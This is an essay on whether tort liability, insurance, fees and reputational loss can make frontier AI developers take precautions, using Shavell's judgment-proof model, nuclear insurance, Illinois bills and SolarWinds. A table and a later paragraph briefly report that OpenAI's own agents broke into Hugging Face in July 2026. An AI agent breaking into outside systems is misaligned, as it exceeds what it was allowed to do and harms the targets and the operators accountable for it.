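Weil wants tort law at the centre of AI governance and would have courts treat frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous. His main reason is that developers know more than regulators about their models. If they had to pay for the harm they cause, they would look for the best precautions themselves, including ones no regulator had thought of. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that lawsuits can adapt to new technology and may be less vulnerable to industry lobbying than a single agency. But they would probably choose regulation if they could have only one, and want liability to fill the gaps in it. They note that causation is hard to prove, cases can take years, and damages can be too large for any company to pay.

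They also worry about overconfident companies. Liability deters managers more when they believe their model is more dangerous, so the company that most underestimates the danger may release its model first. A rule requiring every company to take the same precaution does not depend on what managers believe.

Van der Merwe and colleagues have the better argument on misuse catastrophes. Strict liability would spare victims from proving carelessness, but they would still have to prove the hardest facts, which are who the attacker was, which model the attacker used and whether the attack depended on it. Weil's approach is more promising for smaller crimes that investigators can trace. He proposes punitive damages in these cases to reflect the risk of a larger disaster, and a filter that a developer improves after a shooting might later stop a worse attack. Regulation could also fail to make the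 public safer if it required the wrong safeguard.

Legislators can also protect developers from some lawsuits in exchange for meeting safety standards. An early version of California's SB 813, in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence against suits over injury or property damage. Legislators amended the bill before the governor signed it in September 2026. Certified developers have that defence only if the amendments kept it. Otherwise, they can offer their certification as evidence of reasonable care, which a jury may reject. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such shields give a company less reason to do more than the standard requires. A shield would matter most when an attack can be traced to the developer, because courts are already unlikely to hold the developer liable in other cases.

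## How much of a catastrophe's cost can liability place on a company and its owners?

Victims who win in court cannot collect money that the company does not have. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court would award, and the damages it cannot pay give it no extra reason to be careful. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who has no more reason to avoid an accident that brings $100,000 of liability than one that brings $30,000.

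### Shavell's model

Let *x* be what a company spends on precautions, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, *h* the harm an accident would do, and *y* the company's assets. More spending makes an accident less likely, but each additional dollar helps less than the one before. The best level of precaution for society minimises the total cost:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

Under strict liability the company pays for any accident it causes, careless or not, but never more than its assets. In a simplified version of Shavell's model, a company that cares only about its average costs therefore minimises:

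*x* + *p*(*x*) min(*h*, *y*)

Here min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of *h* and *y*. Society gains from more spending on precaution until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. The company stops when the last dollar reduces its expected payments by one dollar, which happens at a lower level of spending if *y* is smaller than *h*. If *y* is small enough, the company spends nothing on precaution.

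Suppose a $2 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion harm from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, saving society $5 billion. But a company with $100 billion of assets can pay at most that amount, so its expected payment would fall only from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. It would therefore decline to spend $2 billion on the precaution.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. In the example, the precaution would save the company its entire expected payment instead of half.

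| Company's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does it buy the $2 billion precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | No |
| $300 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | Only under negligence |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $10 billion | Yes |

Under negligence, the company buys the precaution once its assets exceed $200 billion, but under strict liability it does so only above $400 billion. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, finds that strict liability produces more care when precautions cost money rather than effort. Victims can't collect money the company has spent on safety, so precautions are slightly cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt. In this example, the effect lowers the strict-liability threshold only slightly, from $400 billion to about $398 billion.

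Negligence has a different weakness. A company that takes the precaution pays for none of the $5 billion of expected harm its model still causes, so it might release a model that does more harm than good.

### What a trillion-dollar valuation changes

Shavell's typical examples of judgment-proof companies were a nightclub owner after a fire and a power utility whose reactor could do billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its IPO price, so it belongs in the last row of the table. In theory, it would buy the precaution under either rule.

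But victims could not collect most of that $1.5 trillion. A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and the price reflects the profits investors hope for over many years. Anthropic had roughly $239 billion of cash after the IPO. If a court ordered it to pay $1 trillion, customers and engineers would start to leave, and the shares would be worth far less by the time anyone tried to sell them. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are paid from that collateral first. Victims then share what remains with other creditors, including suppliers claiming for broken contracts. Anthropic has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

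Victims can sometimes take over the company. When the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville emerged from bankruptcy in 1988, a trust for people harmed by its products received rights to up to 80% of its shares. The shares had value because the company's factories kept making building materials. An AI company has less to hand over, because its staff can resign and its models may be out of date within a year.

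Liability deters a company's owners according to how much they stand to lose, which can exceed what victims collect. If damages bankrupt Anthropic, its shareholders lose the full value of their shares, even if victims recover only a fraction of it. For the owners' incentives, *y* is therefore closer to the company's market value than to its cash. The owners of today's largest developers are thus much less insulated from liability than calling those companies "judgment-proof" would imply.

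Their wealth is still small compared with the cost of a pandemic. In October 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Lost output made up $7.6 trillion of this, and the rest was the value they put on early deaths, lasting illness and poorer mental health. Even if victims could sell all of Anthropic at its IPO price, they would recover only about 9% of that cost. Its cash alone would cover about 1.5%.

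Victims also have to win in court, which they would do 6% of the time under the invented odds used earlier for tracing an attack and proving the case. The $2 billion precaution would then save a company worth $1 trillion only $300 million in expected damages, so the company would decline it even though it could pay the whole award. For the largest developers, the difficulty of proving a case may therefore weaken deterrence more than a lack of assets does.

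The $100 million safeguard cuts the chance of a pandemic by a tenth of a percentage point. If the pandemic alone reduced a $1.5 trillion company's value by 30%, a lawsuit could take at most the remaining $1.05 trillion. At the same 6% odds, reducing the risk of that loss would be worth 0.1% × 6% × $1.05 trillion, or $63 million, to shareholders. That would add to the $450 million they would save through the lower risk of economic damage, but it would not cover the safeguard's cost by itself.

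### What shareholders and executives can lose

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. An investor with $10 billion of Anthropic shares and $5 billion in other investments could lose the $10 billion in a lawsuit against Anthropic, but the $5 billion would be safe. The rule lets millions of people own small pieces of a company without watching its every decision. It also means nobody has to pay for harm that exceeds the company's assets.

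Courts occasionally set limited liability aside, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, mainly when owners treat the company's money as their own or set the company up with too little to meet its obligations. In 1991, the legal scholar Robert Thompson examined about 1,600 American cases and found none in which a court had held shareholders of a publicly traded company liable this way. Shavell suggests extending liability to other parties with assets, but this reduces risk only if those parties can control what the company does. Google and Amazon have the assets to pay for Anthropic's mistakes, but Anthropic's co-founders control most of the votes.

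An executive who personally commits or directs a wrong can be liable for it, even when acting for the company. Someone who ordered a model's release after staff had warned that its filters did not work would be at greater risk than someone who merely held a senior job. British Columbia is suing Sam Altman as well as OpenAI, but no court has decided whether he is personally responsible. Companies usually promise to cover their executives' legal costs, but this helps only while the company can pay.

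Directors' and officers' insurance pays when the company cannot. It covers legal fees, settlements and court awards, mainly in suits by shareholders and regulators. Most policies exclude claims for injury, death and damaged property, so they would usually not pay the families of people killed in an attack. They also exclude deliberate fraud, normally once a court has established it.

Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for ignoring a danger in bad faith. Boeing's shareholders did so after two crashes of its 737 Max killed 346 people. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million. Insurers paid all of it, and the money went to Boeing rather than to the victims' families. A suit like this can damage a director's reputation, but individuals pay for very little of the harm out of their own wealth.

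### How the Sacklers took their money out of Purdue

Owners who see lawsuits coming may have years to take money out of their company. Purdue Pharma, owned by members of the Sackler family, made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. In 2007 an affiliate of the company and three executives pleaded guilty to charges over misleading marketing. According to the US Supreme Court, the family withdrew about $11 billion over the next decade, roughly three quarters of Purdue's assets. Nearly half of that money went to taxes.

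Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and creditors claimed more than $40 trillion. The Sacklers did not file for bankruptcy. They offered to pay Purdue's creditors several billion dollars, eventually up to $6 billion, if the court protected them from all lawsuits over opioids, including suits by people who had not agreed to the deal. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in June 2024 that bankruptcy law did not allow this protection.

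The ruling gave victims more bargaining power. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a new plan in which the Sacklers give up Purdue and pay between $6.5 billion and $7 billion over 15 years. Creditors who reject the settlement can still sue the family. The payments exceed what remained of the family's withdrawals after tax, but the family had years to invest that money and can spread out the payments.

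Purdue is therefore a mixed precedent. Limited liability did not fully protect its owners, the Sacklers, partly because many of the claims concerned their own conduct as directors. But they remained very rich, and the bankruptcy proceedings took six years to produce a plan that survived.

AI developers have had little profit to pay out, so their owners could not take money out of the company as the Sacklers did, but insiders can sell their shares. Creditors can sometimes recover money that a company paid its owners while it was insolvent or trying to cheat its creditors, though usually only if the payments were made in the last few years. If an Anthropic engineer sells shares to a pension fund, no money leaves Anthropic, so creditors have nothing to recover. The engineer keeps the cash, and the pension fund bears the loss if victims later win damages. Once their lock-up periods end, Anthropic's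 insiders will be able to sell shares so that they have less to lose from a catastrophe, without making the company any less dangerous.

### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil proposes to address the judgment-proof problem, in which a company can't pay for all the harm it causes, by making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been much worse, he would let courts add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took.

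In the earlier example, a company with $100 billion of assets would not pay $900 billion of a $1 trillion harm. At a 1% chance of that harm, the unpaid part averages $9 billion. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 30% chance of causing a small attack that victims can trace to the company. If courts added $30 billion of punitive damages after a small attack, the company would expect to pay an additional $9 billion, which equals the average unpaid harm. The $2 billion precaution, if it halved both risks, would then save the company $5 billion, the same amount it saves society.

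The method depends on small attacks being common enough. If the chance of a small attack were only 5%, the punitive damages would have to be $180 billion. That is more than the company has, so they would be uncollectable, like damages for the catastrophe itself.

American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle to very large punitive awards. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would be lawful. If a small attack did $50 million of harm, a $30 billion punitive award would be 600 times the harm. In 2007 the court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for injuring people who were not part of the case. Punishing a company for deaths that a worse attack might have caused would be even harder to justify under that ruling.

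Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises the constitutional problem and three practical ones. Courts may struggle to find small harms linked to the catastrophic risk, their estimates of that risk would vary widely, and the award would be such an unclear signal that a company might prefer to spend its money on better lawyers. The objection about estimates is the hardest to answer for bioterrorism. A jury in a case about one failed poisoning would have to judge how much more likely the same model made a pandemic, which biologists disagree about.

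### Compulsory insurance

A company that had to insure against the whole $1 trillion harm could no longer ignore the part it cannot pay. A fair premium would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so the company would save money by spending $2 billion on the precaution. Few companies would buy such a policy voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover harm that would otherwise fall on others. For a company with $100 billion of assets, that share would be nine tenths.

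Shavell showed that compulsory insurance can also make matters worse. If the insurer cannot tell whether a company took a precaution, it has to charge the same premium either way, so a fully insured company gains nothing by paying for the precaution and doesn't take it. Without insurance, the company would at least have risked losing its own assets.

An insurer could check whether an AI developer has filters, but would find it harder to judge whether those filters would stop a determined biologist next year. Insurers estimate the risk of house fires from millions of past claims, but there has never been an AI-enabled pandemic, so they would have to rely on tests by the developer or outside experts.

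Insurers could not sell $1 trillion of cover in any case. The insurance broker Aon estimated that all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had about $715 billion of capital at the end of 2024, and they need that money for hurricanes and earthquakes too. The law would therefore have to require much less cover, which would leave the largest harms uninsured.

Governments could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that requiring either minimum assets or liability insurance can keep companies with few assets out of a market, even when their work would be worthwhile. In AI, a high minimum would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors.

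### The nuclear industry's system

The United States has required nuclear power companies to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of each large site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The companies owe nothing above that amount, and Congress decides what to do about the remaining costs.

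*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes something similar for AI. Only developers would be liable for catastrophes and for accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Their liability would be strict but capped, and they would have to buy insurance. Trout argues that nuclear insurers do more than pay claims, since they employ engineers who inspect plants and give advice. The industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, once shared warnings that had been ignored with a company's board and the regulator, which helped get two senior executives dismissed.

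Critics object that the limit is a subsidy. Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 23 trillion yen, or over $150 billion, about ten times the American fund. Trout replies that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, so a legal limit does no harm if it is well above what the company could pay. He also suggests that raising the limit far beyond $200 billion would lead companies to do less business rather than take more care.

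The growth of AI companies has weakened that reply, because $200 billion is now less than Anthropic's cash after its IPO and a small fraction of what its shareholders could lose. In the earlier example, a $200 billion limit would also reduce the saving from the precaution to $1 billion under strict liability, so a $1 trillion company would no longer buy it. A limit tied to each company's market value would avoid this, though insurers would find it harder to price.

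Nuclear power is also an imperfect comparison for misuse. An inspector can visit a reactor and check its pumps, and an accident can happen without anyone searching for the part that nobody checked, as an attacker would.

### Fees paid to the government

For harms too large for insurers, Trout proposes that the government promise to cover the damage and charge developers a fee based on their risk. Nuclear plant operators once paid fees for government cover too, but these depended only on the plant's maximum power output, so running a plant more safely did not lower them. Under Trout's plan, any company training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on regular surveys of experts about the probability of various disasters.

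Developers know a lot about their own models, but they would want to understate the danger. Trout suggests a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more when their answer is more common than the group predicted. Under certain assumptions, this makes honesty the best strategy for anyone who expects most other people to be honest. Most of those surveyed would be independent experts, and a developer's answers might not count towards its own fee.

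The government would spend part of the money on safety research, using a formula that rewards projects with broad support. In its basic form, the formula adds the square roots of the contributions to a project and squares the sum. A project would get $100 million if ten developers gave $1 million each, but only $10 million if one developer gave $10 million.

The main objection is that honest experts can be wrong. If they recognised only half of the benefit of the $2 billion precaution, the fee would fall by $2.5 billion and the company would still buy the precaution. If they recognised only a quarter, the fee would fall by $1.25 billion and the company would not buy it. The scoring method also rewards unexpected agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody can check a forecast of a 1% chance of catastrophe against what happened. A fee would still make companies pay when nobody could link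 their models to an attack, which no lawsuit can do.

### Making developers pay for one another

Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that other frontier developers pay what the responsible company cannot, an arrangement similar to the nuclear industry's second layer of insurance. The proposal is meant to give companies a reason to watch one another, since engineers at a competitor may recognise a dangerous shortcut sooner than a regulator.

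Suppose five developers with $100 billion each share liability for the $1 trillion harm. The $2 billion precaution would still save the careless company only $0.5 billion, because the most it can lose is its own $100 billion, whether or not liability is shared. But the precaution would now also save the other four $0.5 billion each, bringing the total to $2.5 billion. Since this is more than the precaution costs, it would pay the developers to fund it jointly or to force the careless company to adopt it.

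Careful companies would object to paying for careless ones and would need some power over them. The companies would have to share safety information without sharing prices and plans, which competition law forbids. A developer in another country, or one that publishes open-weight models and has few assets, could stay outside the arrangement. A severe pandemic would damage all five companies at once, just when they had to pay.

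### Will insurers make AI safer?

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance makes an industry safer when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh the carelessness that comes from being insured. Insurers can refuse customers, charge riskier ones more, inspect them and fund safety research. But Trout acknowledges that some insurers have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to treat safety requirements as a formality and hide information.

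Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that mainly injure people who are not customers. If a product hurts its buyers, sales fall and the company has a reason to fix it, but pandemic victims who were never customers cannot stop buying. He also thinks founders tend to be overconfident. He recommends a narrow legal requirement that a few major developers insure themselves against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer or a mutual owned by its members. He would not let a company meet this requirement through an insurer it alone owns.

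Trout's case for a single insurer is persuasive, because competing insurers have little reason to pay for research that helps their rivals. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the growth of AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the study. He concludes that the arrangement he recommends is unlikely to develop without a new law.

Insurers have recently sought the option to exclude AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The Financial Times had reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million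 of cover for new AI risks, though some of the newspaper's sources put the amount lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.03% of a $1 trillion harm.

### Laws that would limit liability

Scholars were looking for ways to increase developers' liability, but Illinois bill SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability for "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill, arguing that it would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

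The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would give a developer this protection from liability only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer would also have to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model, and follow the protocol before releasing the model. The protection would clearly cover biological weapons. It probably would not cover a blackout caused by human hackers using AI, because for harms that don't involve weapons of mass destruction, it would apply only when a model acted without meaningful human intervention.

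Weil told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible", because it would give developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for very weak requirements. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that when a company does something highly dangerous, courts do not usually ask whether it meant to cause harm. Because of the bill's threshold, a careless developer could have owed damages for a biological attack that killed 99 people and injured no one else, but nothing for one that killed 100.

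In Shavell's terms, the bill would have set *y* to zero for careless developers in the cases where the harm is largest. The company in the worked example would have lost even its $0.5 billion incentive to take the precaution. OpenAI could pay far more than the damages from a $1 billion attack, so the bill can't be defended on the grounds that nobody could collect the money.

SB 3444 did not pass that spring, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). By then OpenAI's position was shifting, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a different Illinois bill, which requires outside auditors to check developers' safety practices, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

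Reports that AI developers want immunity for mass-casualty harm are therefore accurate about OpenAI in spring 2026 but wrong about Anthropic. OpenAI's support for the bill is evidence that it took the threat of liability seriously, since a company that expected never to pay would have had less reason to back it. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid the cost of fighting weak claims.

The Illinois audit law does not give victims a new way to collect damages. Only the state can enforce it, and the audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary the law firm McDermott wrote before the governor signed the bill. An auditor's warning could still help victims prove negligence, as an internal report could.

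## Do companies lose customers and value when their products are used in attacks?

Customers can leave a company without proving anything in court, so lost reputation (*R* in the formula for expected loss) could make developers more careful even where victims could never win damages. That depends on whether customers, investors and recruits turn away from a company whose product helped an attacker. Economists have mostly studied this through changes in share prices.

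### How an event study works

An event study compares a company's share price after some news with the price it would probably have had otherwise. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, use the standard method, which starts from the abnormal return of company *i* on day *t*:

abnormal return = *r*ᵢₜ − (αᵢ + βᵢ*r*ₘₜ)

Here *r*ᵢₜ is the percentage change in the company's share price that day, and *r*ₘₜ is the change in the whole market. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is the share's usual daily change when the market is flat. Armour and colleagues estimate α and β from 260 trading days before the news, then add up the abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after.

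Suppose a share falls by 5% on a day when the market falls by 2%, with an α of zero and a β of 1.2. The market explains a fall of 2.4%, so the abnormal return is −2.6%. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $260 million. Researchers then subtract what the company will have to pay:

reputational loss = abnormal fall in value − expected fines and damages

If fines and damages come to $100 million, the other $160 million is profit that investors expect the company to lose because people no longer want to deal with it.

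That remainder also includes anything else the researchers did not subtract, such as the effect of fears about new regulation. Investors may misjudge the news, and share prices over a few days cannot reflect a loss that nobody foresaw.

The method also needs a share price. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock market, and Anthropic's have traded on one only since November 2026, so Anthropic won't have 260 days of prices until late 2027. Alphabet's shares are publicly traded, but the effect of a Gemini scandal on their price might be hard to detect because Alphabet also profits from advertising.

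### What data breaches and mass shootings cost companies

*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kim and colleagues, 2020) is a study of American companies from which hackers stole personal data. *Traders, guns, and money* (Gopal and Greenwood, 2017) is a study of Smith & Wesson and Sturm Ruger, the two gun makers listed on the US stock market.

| Events | Number | Window | Average change beyond the market's |
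|---|---|---|---|
| Data breaches, 2005–2017 (Kamiya and colleagues) | 165 | 3 days | −0.84% |
| Breaches that exposed financial data | 118 | 3 days | −1.09% |
| Other breaches | 47 | 3 days | −0.23% (could be chance) |
| Mass shootings, 2009–2013 (Gopal and Greenwood) | 93 | 5 days | About −1.25% |

These losses are small, even though the victims of a data breach are often the company's own customers. Kamiya and colleagues also compared companies that had lost financial data with similar companies that had not been hacked. Sales growth was about three percentage points lower at the hacked companies, and most of the effect was at large companies and retailers.

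The same researchers also report a loss of $104 billion across 75 attacks. They chose those attacks because the share price had fallen, so the figure can't be used to estimate the cost of a typical breach.

Competitors' shares fell too, by 0.37% over three days. Investors apparently thought less of the whole industry after a breach, and this effect outweighed any hope that customers would switch to a rival.

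*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) includes a model in which a breach harms a financially healthy company's reputation only if people learn something new about the risk from it. AI developers already publish long warnings about how criminals might misuse their models, so a small attack might not surprise investors much, but one that killed thousands of people would probably still shock them.

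The gun makers' losses may have had little to do with reputation. Americans often buy more guns after a mass shooting, partly because they expect tighter laws. Gopal and Greenwood think investors feared the same laws. The share-price effect appeared only when the killer had used a handgun, and it was no clearer when children were among the victims. It also faded after 2010, as shootings continued and Congress did not act.

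Even the 1.25% may be due to chance, because shares this volatile can produce a convincing pattern by accident. The largest one-day fall in the researchers' daily results came three days before the shootings, so the shootings cannot have caused it.

Gun makers' shares rose after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022. Greenwood reported in The Conversation (2022) that Ruger had gained more than 6.6% in about a week and Smith & Wesson more than 12%. The S&P 500 rose by about 4% over the same days, so the wider market's rise accounts for a good part of Ruger's gain but less of Smith & Wesson's. Greenwood later told Time that mass shootings had become too frequent for anyone to isolate their effect on share prices.

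### Why harm to strangers costs less

When a company cheats its customers, they learn that dealing with it is risky. They leave or demand better terms, and investors mark down its shares. If the company harms strangers instead, its customers learn nothing bad about the product they buy.

Armour and colleagues tested this directly, using 40 penalties that British regulators announced between 2001 and January 2011. The regulators kept each investigation secret until they had settled the fine and any compensation, so investors usually learned everything at once.

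In 26 cases the company had harmed its customers or investors, for instance by selling them unsuitable financial products. Shares in these companies fell by 2.62%. Fines and compensation explained 0.31 percentage points of the fall, and the remaining 2.31 points were reputational loss. In the other 14 cases the harm fell on outsiders, for example because a bank had checked poorly for money laundering. Shares in those companies rose by 0.24%, which could easily be chance.

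Fourteen cases is a small sample, and money laundering rarely has visible victims. Pollution is a better comparison for a pathogen because both can make strangers ill. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies which broke American environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little or none of the loss was reputational. The sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary of the paper by Mirova, an asset manager. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer cases and again found no significant reputational loss on average.

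Armour and colleagues argue on VoxEU that regulators should impose much larger penalties when a company harms outsiders, because customers and investors won't punish it. Their argument applies to most bioterrorism, since the victims need not have used the model that helped the attacker. It applies less well to a cyberattack that affects a developer's own business customers.

### SolarWinds

The closest precedent for a software maker is SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion program monitors computer networks. In December 2020 the company disclosed that hackers had hidden a back door in Orion's updates. Up to 18,000 customers had installed a compromised update. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and said the hackers had gone on to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

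SolarWinds' shares fell by about 25% in two days and about 35% by the end of the month, according to the SEC (2023), the US securities regulator. The wider market rose slightly over those weeks, so adjusting for it would make the loss a little larger. The company had been worth roughly $7 billion, so it lost around $2.5 billion in market value.

Most SolarWinds customers stayed after the hack. CRN's *SolarWinds Notches 87 Percent Customer Renewal Rate Despite Hack* (2021) reports that 87% renewed their maintenance contracts in the first quarter of 2021, compared with more than 90% in the past. The company had expected worse. Its largest customer, in the federal government, renewed and bought more. By then, only one customer, the email security company Mimecast, had publicly announced it was leaving, after the hackers used SolarWinds' Orion software to breach Mimecast.

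The rolling 12-month renewal rate fell from 92% to 88% in the year after the disclosure (SiliconANGLE, 2024), which means the share of contracts not renewed rose by half, from 8% to 12%. A year after the hack, quarterly revenue was down by only 1.9%, and the chief executive said renewals were almost back to normal (Fortune, 2021).

CRN reports that SolarWinds' licence revenue fell by a third in early 2021, although its total revenue grew by 4%. Some of that drop may reflect a move from licences to subscriptions, but the figures are also what one would expect if existing customers found Orion too much trouble to replace while new buyers could easily choose another product. Many of an AI developer's business customers can switch to a competitor's model by changing a few lines of code, so a developer could lose customers faster than SolarWinds did.

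SolarWinds' direct costs were small compared with the fall in its share value. It spent $18–19 million on the clean-up in the first quarter of 2021, part of which its insurers paid. Shareholders sued, and the case settled for $26 million, which insurance also covered. The shareholders' lawyers, BLB&G, alleged that the private equity firms that controlled SolarWinds had sold more than $450 million of stock less than a week before the hack was disclosed. The firms denied knowing about the hack when they sold. Owners who did learn of an incident before the public could avoid the reputational loss by selling early.

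In October 2023 the SEC charged SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, with fraud and internal control failures. It alleged that they had told investors only about generic risks while knowing of specific weaknesses. One engineer's 2018 presentation had called the company's remote access system "not very secure". The SEC also asked a court to ban Brown from serving as an officer or director of a public company. Cleary Gottlieb's *SDNY Court Dismisses Several SEC Claims Against SolarWinds and its CISO* (2024) notes that the SEC had never before sued a chief information security officer.

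In July 2024, a judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, including the claims that the company's securities filings were false and that its system for disclosing problems had failed (Downes, Friedlander and Prager, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*, 2024). He let one fraud claim continue, over a statement about the company's security practices (CRN, *Judge Throws Out Most Of SEC’s SolarWinds Sunburst Lawsuit*). The two sides reached a settlement in principle a year later (Bloomberg Government, *SEC Reaches Settlement With SolarWinds Over Sunburst Breach*, 2025). On 20 November 2025, the SEC dropped the case for good. Its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives no reason beyond the agency's discretion.

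Investors in December 2020 could not have known that the legal costs would be so low. Part of the 35% fall in SolarWinds' share price was therefore probably due to fear of fines that were never imposed, not lost reputation. The victims were also SolarWinds' own customers, so its loss is a high estimate of what an AI developer would lose after an attack on people who aren't its customers.

### AI companies after their incidents

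The table compares figures from before and after three incidents, and the figures come from company announcements and press reports. Anthropic's revenue figures are annual rates, meaning a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve.

| Incident | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discloses GTG-1002's espionage, November 2025 | Nearly $7 billion a year (October 2025) | $14 billion a year (February 2026) |
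| Reports that OpenAI had closed the Tumbler Ridge killer's account without telling police, February 2026 | About 800 million weekly ChatGPT users (October 2025) | Over 900 million (late February 2026) |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | About $2 billion a month (March 2026) | About $3.3 billion a month (July–September 2026) |

None of the three incidents stopped the growth. Five days after Anthropic's disclosure, Microsoft and Nvidia announced that they would invest up to $15 billion in the company. GTG-1002's targets mostly had no connection to Anthropic, and the company had caught the attack itself, so reporting it may have improved its reputation somewhat with customers.

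The Tumbler Ridge comparison is weak because the later figure dates from only about a week after the reports. A much larger controversy followed almost at once, when OpenAI announced an agreement on 27 February to supply its models to the US military. The next day, the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart. Angry users can leave quickly, but these users were reacting to OpenAI's own decision, which people may find easier to condemn than a crime by one of its users.

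Also, OpenAI's own agents carried out the Hugging Face breach, not an outsider misusing its model. If customers forgave that, they would probably forgive a similar attack by a criminal using OpenAI's model. But nobody can tell from the revenue whether customers forgave the breach.

If OpenAI earned about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but would have earned $10.5 billion without the breach, the breach cost it $500 million, five times the price of the safeguard imagined earlier. Its sales would still have grown rapidly. A shortage of computing power can hide such a loss completely. When a developer has more demand than it can serve, other customers take up the capacity freed by those who leave, so sales fall only if the lost demand exceeds the surplus.

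Comparing OpenAI with a competitor would help a little, since both benefit from the AI boom. But the competitor may gain OpenAI's lost customers, which would exaggerate the damage, or suffer from the same scandal, which would hide it. Customers also switch developers when new models come out, which happens every few weeks. Surveys that asked the same businesses about a developer shortly before and after an incident would be more informative than sales figures.

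Even a loss too small to notice could matter. If an attack traced to a $1.5 trillion company reduced its value by 1%, about as much as a breach of financial data does, its shareholders would lose $15 billion. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of such an attack by one percentage point would be worth $150 million to them. The 1% may be too high, because Armour and colleagues found that larger companies lost a smaller share of their value, and because the victims might have no dealings with the company.

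### Staff and executives

Employees and recruits may care more than customers do about harm to strangers. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google needed its engineers, so it announced that June that it would not renew the contract. The project had not harmed any Google customers, and the money involved was trivial for the company.

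AI developers depend on a few thousand researchers whom every competitor wants to hire, so losing their respect could hurt a developer long before it affected revenue. A resignation after an attack would be hard to interpret, because researchers also leave for more money or to start companies, and those with unsold shares have a reason to stay. Google's work on Project Maven and OpenAI's military agreement were the companies' own decisions. By contrast, staff might blame managers less for an attacker who got past safeguards they had honestly tried to build, and more if the managers had ignored warnings.

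Senior executives face modest financial penalties for a breach. Kamiya and colleagues found that after a breach of financial data, the share of a chief executive's pay that came from bonuses fell by five percentage points, but total pay did not change significantly. SolarWinds' chief executive at the time of the intrusion had announced his departure months before the company discovered it. The personal consequences fell on Brown, who ran security and was closest to the failure but had less power than the chief executive to prevent it. He spent two years defending himself against a fraud case that ended with no finding against him.

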